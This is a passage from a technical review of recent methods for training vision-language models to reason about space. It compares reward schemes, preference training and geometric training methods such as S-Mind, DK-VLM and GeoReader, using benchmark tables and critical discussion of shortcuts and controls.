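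The table gives accuracy on two spatial benchmarks and on ViLP, a test of language shortcuts. ViLP pairs each question with some pictures that fit what a model would expect from the text and others that the model must look at to answer correctly. Li and colleagues used the same training data for both methods.

| Model and training | MMSI-Bench | OmniSpatial | ViLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 24.0 | 27.3 | 45.1 |
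| Reward for answers only | 21.9 | 31.1 | 51.3 |
| Vision-SR1 | 27.7 | 44.2 | 52.6 |
| Mimo-VL-7B, none | 28.2 | 40.3 | 56.4 |
| Reward for answers only | 27.7 | 40.4 | 58.2 |
| Vision-SR1 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 59.3 |

Vision-SR1's multi-image results are weak. On MMSI-Bench, where guessing scores 25%, it raised Qwen's score to only 27.7% and did not change Mimo's. Qwen gained much more on OmniSpatial, but Mimo gained only 2.4 points. On ViLP, most of Qwen's improvement came from the ordinary reward for answers, and the reward for descriptions added 1.3 points.

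Li and colleagues also measured a language shortcut rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly even though its description is insufficient. They tested sufficiency by having Gemini 2.5 Flash try to answer from the description alone. With the reward for descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate fell on three of seven benchmarks, rose on three and stayed the same on one. The plain average of the seven rates is 8.7% with or without the reward, although the paper gives averages of 9.8% and 10.1%. The largest rise, from 10.8% to 13.4%, was on RealWorldQA, which asks about spatial details in real photographs. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the plain average fell from 9.1% to 8.4%.

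### An added word that attracts the answer

The answer options can mislead a model even when the model has the relevant information from the picture. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a case in which a model correctly chose between "left" and "right", whichever was listed first. When they added "behind" as a third option, the model chose it in all six orders.

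A question counts as solved only if the model answers correctly in every order of the options, not just in every rotation. This rule is meant to keep option-order bias from affecting the results. There are 2 orders for two options, 6 for three and 24 for four. The scoring is so strict that a model that was right 95% of the time in each order, independently, would solve only 29% of the four-option questions.

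Ma and colleagues tested nine open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They selected 55 combinations of model, scene type and options in which accuracy was perfect with two options and fell by at least 80 points when a third was added. The average drop was 97.8 points. When they replaced the third option with "quartz", "violin" or "lantern", the average drop was only 16.7 points, so the meaning of the added word mattered more than the number of options.

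Even when the models answered wrongly, a linear probe could read the correct relation from their internal states with 99.8% accuracy. With blank pictures, the probe's accuracy fell to 13.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The information must therefore have come from the pictures, unlike in the above-below questions that Liao and colleagues tested.

The repair uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The training pictures show only a pyramid and a torus in different arrangements. Ma and colleagues trained small adapters in the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. They balanced the preferred and rejected letters within each scene and option order, so favouring a particular word or letter would bring no net gain.

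The table shows the percentage of questions solved in every order, first for the 55 selected cases and then for all nine models on six test sets.

| Options | Selected, before | Selected, after | All test sets, before | All test sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100.0 | 99.9 | 64.9 | 84.9 |
| Three | 2.2 | 91.7 | 41.8 | 74.4 |
| Four | 3.8 | 81.6 | 27.8 | 62.1 |

The results for all test sets are the better measure, because Ma and colleagues chose the 55 cases because they showed failures. With four options, the average rose by 68 points for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, 12 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 3 for Qwen2-VL-7B. On VSR, one of the public test sets, no repaired model solved more than 44% of the four-option questions.

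Supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs worked about as well as DPO, so the benefit doesn't depend on preference training. Changing the prompt didn't help much. The repair also raised four-option scores by 7 points on pictures of one object on or under another, two relations absent from the training data.

This is good evidence that balanced training can remove a preference for certain words, but it does not show that the models learned new geometry, since the correct relation could already be read from their internal states. The balancing also does not remove shortcuts in the picture. If both training objects stand on the ground, the height rule will still usually give the preferred answer.

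### Robust answers and consistent reasoning

A model can also follow a misleading statement in the prompt instead of the picture. Zhao, Shah and colleagues tested this on spatial benchmarks in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (March 2026) by adding captions that suggested a wrong answer or starting the model's reasoning with a false claim. Both changes lowered the accuracy of five open models that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, were less affected.

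Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 32,000 spatial questions, 15,000 counting questions and, in some runs, about 2,000 geometry problems. In one version, they added text to 40% of the spatial and counting prompts. The added text was a correct caption, a wrong caption, a correct opening to the reasoning or a wrong opening, in equal shares. The correct additions kept the model from learning to distrust every caption.

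This augmentation brought accuracy with misleading captions close to its normal level. It helped less when the reasoning started with a false claim. The written reasoning also became less faithful as training went on, even on ordinary prompts. "Faithful" here means that the reasoning's conclusion matches the final answer, as judged by another language model, so a faithful response can still describe the picture wrongly.

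The researchers next gave credit only when an answer was both correct and consistent with the reasoning. This kept answers and reasoning aligned, but combining it with augmentation made training unstable. In one test, a caption wrongly placed celery sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The model trained with augmentation alone described the picture and correctly answered "carrot sticks", while the model trained with both methods repeated the caption and answered "celery sticks".

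The added condition, that the reasoning must match the answer, can favour copying the caption. Suppose a model that examines the picture is right 70% of the time, and its reasoning matches its answer in 70% of those cases, so it earns credit on 49% of questions. A model that copies the caption is right half the time, because half the captions are correct, and its reasoning always matches its answer, so it earns credit on 50%. Without the condition, the first model would earn credit on 70% of questions and the second on 50%.

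Zhao and colleagues also found that results varied greatly between training runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than between training datasets. Differences of about a point, like those between some versions of CFPO, are therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs.

Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, had more success with consistency in April 2026, though without training on misleading captions. They set minimum scores for consistency and for accurate descriptions of the picture. After each batch, the weight λ on each requirement changes according to

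λ ← λ + η(τ − c),

where τ is the minimum, c the batch's score and η the step size. The weight rises while the model falls short, and falls towards zero once it meets the minimum. The consistency score counts only correct answers, so the model can't raise it with wrong answers that match their reasoning.

On seven spatial benchmarks, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer fell from 24.5% with ordinary GRPO to 1.7%, and accuracy rose. Simply adding the scores to the reward had reduced contradictions but lowered accuracy, and multiplying them had worsened both.

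A second vision-language model judges whether each sentence fits the picture, so this reward depends on the judge's spatial ability. If the judge also mistakes height for distance, it will approve a false sentence such as "The cup on the cake stand is farther away than the bowl."

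## Training models to represent the scene's geometry

Geometric training teaches a model to predict where things are as well as to answer questions. S-Mind, a method from November 2026, uses up to about 1,800 target numbers per image, nearly all of them coordinates of points in the room. Fu, Yu and colleagues built S-Mind on the open model Qwen3.5 and compared it with versions trained on the same worked solutions without the geometric targets (*Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence*, 2026).

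### An internal scene in twelve tokens

For a question with four pictures, S-Mind adds twelve extra tokens, two for each picture and four for the cameras. They come after the pictures, so they can draw on all of them. During training, a small network called the readout predicts geometry from these tokens' vectors. Given a patch's row and column, it predicts the three-dimensional position of whatever the patch shows, once relative to the first camera and once relative to the patch's own camera. It also predicts where each later camera stood and which way it faced. The readout never receives the pictures, so the geometry has to come from the extra tokens.

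The first stage of training penalises errors in these predictions on 16,292 sets of pictures from ScanNet and MindCube. A point's position relative to the first camera follows from its position relative to the camera that photographed it and that camera's placement. This overlap between the targets is deliberate, because it requires the predictions to fit together into one scene.

In the second stage, the model learns from 7,500 solutions that GPT-6 Astra wrote with the help of a map that S-Mind never receives. Each step names a viewpoint, such as that of image 2, and then describes what is visible from there. Whenever S-Mind names a viewpoint, it emits the extra tokens again, and their target is the same scene relative to that viewpoint:

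p′ = T⁻¹p.

Here p is a point's position relative to the first camera, decoded from the original tokens, and T is the position and heading of the new viewpoint. For two objects on a table, the left-right part of this calculation is again R cos θ + D sin θ. The third stage is GRPO with a reward only for the final answer. S-Mind doesn't need the readout to answer questions.

### Comparison with fine-tuning and GRPO

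The table gives accuracy in per cent for versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

| Version | MindCube-Tiny | SPAR-Bench | BLINK | ViewSpatial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.3 | 46.2 | 68.3 | 41.6 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.8 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 44.6 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | 76.8 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 47.8 | 65.1 |
| S-Mind, before GRPO | 82.3 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| S-Mind, after GRPO | 88.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 | 54.3 | 72.8 |

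S-Mind's average is close to the 73.6% that GPT-6 Astra scored at low reasoning effort. But this version of S-Mind beat Astra only on MindCube and SPAR-Bench, the two benchmarks whose training questions it was trained on.

Models trained on MindCube's questions can learn to infer some answers from the wording. The ordinary fine-tuned and GRPO versions could learn this too, so it may raise all the trained scores without explaining S-Mind's lead. Extra computation doesn't explain the lead either, because adding the tokens without geometric targets changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while adding the targets raised MindCube accuracy from 74.0% to 81.8%.

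However, the geometric stage also gave S-Mind thousands of extra picture sets, and Fu and colleagues didn't train a control model on the same pictures with a different task. They trained each version only once. On rotation questions, the larger, 9-billion-parameter S-Mind scored lower than plain GRPO, at 81.5% versus 83.0%.

### Looking for a shared scene inside the models

To compare what the models represent, the researchers froze each model, added new tokens after the images, and trained only those tokens and a readout. They counted a point as recovered if its predicted position was within a quarter of the average point distance in that set. The table shows the results for S-Mind before GRPO.

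| Percentage correct | Before training | Fine-tuning | GRPO | S-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the first picture | 60.6 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 86.3 |
| Points in later pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 65.1 |
| Points in later pictures, sets of eight | 4.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 50.5 |
| Direction of points from a newly named viewpoint | 32.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 82.2 |

To place the points of later pictures relative to the first camera, a model must relate the views. The other versions did little better at this than the controls, which scored about 9%. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since an untrained Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters recovered 23.1% of the points in later pictures. For directions from a new viewpoint, guessing would give 25%.

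Fu and colleagues conclude that ordinary models represent each view well but separately. The first row is weak evidence that they represent each view well, because a control without the real geometry recovered 53.8% of those points. A different probe gives better evidence, as it identified the relation between two objects in a single picture correctly about 87% of the time. The comparison also favours S-Mind somewhat, because its training taught the model to supply geometry to tokens of this kind. Another model might encode the same information in a form the readout can't recover.

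The models' answers support the same conclusion, though. On 274 MindCube questions about how the camera moved between two pictures, the version trained with ordinary fine-tuning scored 53.3% and the one trained with GRPO scored 56.6%. Every error put the second camera on the mirrored side, so these models were nearly guessing between left and right, as most models did on VRRPI-Bench. S-Mind scored 96.4%. Clues in the questions' wording are unlikely to explain its score, since the other two versions were trained on the same questions and stayed close to chance.

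### Four views of a coffee table

One MindCube question shows a coffee table from the front, left, back and right, in that order. The model must identify what is to the right of the table from the viewpoint of image 2. The options are a cream-coloured cabinet, a table and white chair, two blue leather armchairs, and a blue bin.

S-Mind's reasoning placed the bin beyond the coffee table in image 3. It described the view from image 2 as facing the armchairs, with the bin's side of the room to the right. S-Mind correctly chose the bin, while the untrained, fine-tuned and GRPO versions all chose the table and white chair.

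If the first camera faces north, the bin is south of the coffee table, so its depth relative to the table, D, is negative. The second camera faces east, a quarter turn clockwise, so θ is −90°. With R close to zero, the formula reduces to −D, which is positive, so the bin is on the right. A model that placed the bin north of the table would get the sign of D wrong and put the bin on the left.

The scenes decoded from the other versions contain errors of this sort. The four photographs are bunched together in front of image 1, within its field of view, so objects from opposite sides of the room end up together. At least one camera in each of these scenes also faces the wrong way, whereas every camera in S-Mind's scene faces roughly the right way. But the researchers decoded S-Mind's scene with its own readout and the others with the probe, so the drawings are less comparable than the percentages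 in the table.

S-Mind's written solution is also consistent with MindCube's neighbouring-picture shortcut, since it identified the object on the right from the next picture. In the other published example, S-Mind likewise used image 4 to answer what is to the right from image 3. Fu and colleagues report no test with the room photographed in the opposite direction, where the shortcut would fail.

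### Whether the answers use the scene

They let S-Mind turn its internal scene to the last viewpoint, then replaced the vectors of the re-emitted tokens with those of the original, unturned scene and let the model finish its answer. This changed 9.1% of the MindCube answers, whereas a random disturbance of the same size changed 1.6%. The replacement changed 28.0% of answers to rotation questions and lowered accuracy on them from 76.0% to 59.5%. But it changed only 4.7% of answers to questions about four views around a central object, like the one about the coffee table. The model could reach most of those answers from the pictures and the reasoning it had already written.

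Two other results suggest that accuracy depends only modestly on turning the scene correctly. When the researchers dropped the geometric targets from the second stage, the re-emitted tokens matched the named camera's view in 40% of cases instead of 97%, yet average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Withholding all the extra tokens from the finished model lowered its average from 72.8% to 70.5%. Fu and colleagues think the second result shows that the spatial ability has become part of the model itself. The geometric training seems to have improved the model, but the improvement could be in a skill other than turning a scene, such as matching objects across pictures.

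In one experiment that came close to testing causal grounding, researchers moved an object in a synthetic scene and used a linear probe to read the relations between objects from the model's internal vectors before and after the move. Where the move changed a relation, the probe was right both times in 27.3% of cases for S-Mind and 24–25% for the other versions. Guessing by independent coin flips would be right both times in 25% of cases. For relations between objects that did not move, the figure for S-Mind was 72.3%.

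They also reordered the photographs and used blank ones as a control for the probe, but again they measured internal vectors rather than answers. S-Mind therefore still needs an ordinary blind test on MindCube and a test of whether its answers change when an object moves.

### Three-dimensional position in attention

S-Mind has to infer the geometry itself, whereas *DK-VLM* (Su, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) gets it from a frozen reconstruction network. That network estimates a three-dimensional point for each visual token and the position and direction of each camera. DK-VLM uses these estimates as a second kind of position code.

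In five layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a parallel attention calculation compares image tokens i and j by

qᵢᵀ Tᵢ⁻¹ Tⱼ kⱼ,

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key vectors. In one group of channels, the matrix Tᵢ combines the direction of token i's camera with the position of the point that the token shows. The product Tᵢ⁻¹Tⱼ then contains the displacement

λCᵢᵀ(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two points, Cᵢ is the rotation of token i's camera and λ sets the scale. If token i shows the bowl in the second picture and token j shows the cup in the first, the displacement includes how far the cup lies to the right of the bowl from camera 2. Another group of channels uses the camera's position in place of the point's.

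A learned gate mixes the result of the new calculation with the model's ordinary attention. The new calculation lets every image token use every other one, regardless of order, but ordinary attention remains causal, so image order can still affect the answer.

| Version | VSI-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Full DK-VLM | 74.3 |
| Without point positions | 71.8 |
| Without camera positions | 72.5 |
| Without either | 70.0 |
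| Without training on distances and directions between tokens | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned on the same data | 69.2 |

The version without either kind of position keeps the extra branch and its parameters, so geometry accounts for about 4.3 of the 5.1 points DK-VLM gained over ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping the original attention was essential. In a smaller experiment, replacing the original attention's usual position codes with the geometry produced garbled answers and a score of 39.1, compared with 59.5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

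Su and colleagues also trained the model on sequences of turns, in which each new heading is the previous one plus the next turn. This raised route-planning accuracy on VSI-Bench from 51.2% to 60.3%.

At test time, Su and colleagues replaced the reconstruction network with four others, which lowered the VSI-Bench score by at most 1.3 points. DK-VLM therefore tolerates small differences between estimates, but this doesn't show that its answers would change accordingly if the estimates differed greatly. Su and colleagues report no tests with blank pictures, exchanged camera positions or counter-heuristic scenes. The model scored 83.8% on MindCube, having trained on that benchmark's training questions, but only 30.8% on MMSI-Bench, where the original Qwen3-VL-8B scored 28.8% and guessing gives 25%.

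### Predicting a view that no picture shows

Supplying geometry doesn't ensure that a model uses it. In *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (March 2026) found that adding features from a reconstruction network helped only slightly with still scenes and could lower scores on moving ones. They then hid some of the ordinary image tokens during training so that the model would rely more on the geometry.

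In *Render to Reason*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in October. A model can answer many training questions from appearance and wording, so training does little to make it use the geometry features. They add a task that requires both appearance and geometry. The model receives five frames from a video and the camera position of a sixth, unseen frame. It must predict what the unseen frame shows on a 16 × 16 grid, using broad classes such as floor, wall and table.

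When the researchers removed the geometry features from a model trained on this task, its prediction resembled the last input frame. A model with the features did more than copy a frame. It labelled 67.0% of the grid squares correctly, whereas copying the best-matching input frame would have given 57.6%.

The table shows results for InternVL3.5-4B. None of these versions trained on MindCube.

| Version | VSI-Bench | MindCube-Tiny | Rotation | Among | Around |
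|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | 37.6 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 62.9 | 39.8 | 30.5 | 39.3 | 48.4 |
| With geometry features | 63.0 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 38.2 | 34.4 |
| With view prediction as well | 64.6 | 41.9 | 32.0 | 41.5 | 50.8 |

On MindCube, adding geometry features alone lowered the overall score, but adding view prediction more than made up for the drop. The final version beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 2.1 points, or about 22 of 1,050 questions, which is weak evidence of better transfer. On rotation questions, it scored 5.5 points below the pretrained model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the video clips seldom included a camera making right-angle turns on the spot. The rotation set has only 200 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

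S-Mind and DK-VLM scored above 80% on MindCube after training on its questions. The 41.9% here better indicates how well geometric training transfers to an unfamiliar benchmark, at least for a small model.

Wu and colleagues also switched the geometry off at test time. Accuracy fell further in the versions trained on view prediction, which suggests they relied on the geometry more. Both versions then did worse than a model fine-tuned without geometry, partly because the input was unlike anything in their training. Neither this study nor the tests of DK-VLM blanked the pictures or used scenes in which a suspected shortcut fails.

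### Predicting the camera's position from a description

In *Predicting Camera Pose from Perspective Descriptions for Spatial Reasoning* (Zhang, Tiwari and colleagues, February 2026), a model called CamCue receives four pictures, their camera positions and a verbal description of another viewpoint. It predicts the position and direction of a camera at that viewpoint. A second network renders the view, and CamCue uses the rendered picture as extra evidence when it answers.

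On the 508 test questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.1% before training and 71.3% after training on answers alone. Learning to predict the camera raised its score to 72.4%, and adding the rendered picture raised it to 80.1%. With the true photograph, it reached 87.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from showing the model a picture of the unseen view that the question asked about. For descriptions written by people, the predicted direction was always within 20° of the true one, but within 5° only 30% of the time.

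Replacing the rendered view with the true one shows that a better picture helps. The study could also have tested whether the answer follows the predicted camera by supplying a view rendered from a deliberately wrong position, such as the opposite side of the room, but it didn't.

### Removing and shuffling the geometry

*GeoReader* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested more directly whether models use the supplied geometry. It first examined 3DThinker, a model trained to produce internal vectors that match a reconstruction network's features. Setting those vectors to zero left the model's MindCube accuracy essentially unchanged, so it had learned to produce geometric information that it didn't need for its answers.

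The GeoReader method converts each picture's camera position and depth map into extra tokens. A frozen vision-language model first has to describe the geometry from these tokens, for example by stating how far the camera moved and turned. This trains the converter to produce tokens the model can interpret. The model then learns to answer questions using them.

In a controlled test on MindCube with camera positions taken from annotations, GeoReader scored 89.2%, compared with 54.7% for a model trained on answers alone. Accuracy fell to 77.2% when Li and colleagues removed the geometry, and to 63.1% when they shuffled the camera positions among the pictures. Because wrong positions lowered accuracy more than missing ones, the answers must depend on which position belongs to which picture. A stricter test would count how often the model gave the answer that the shuffled positions imply.
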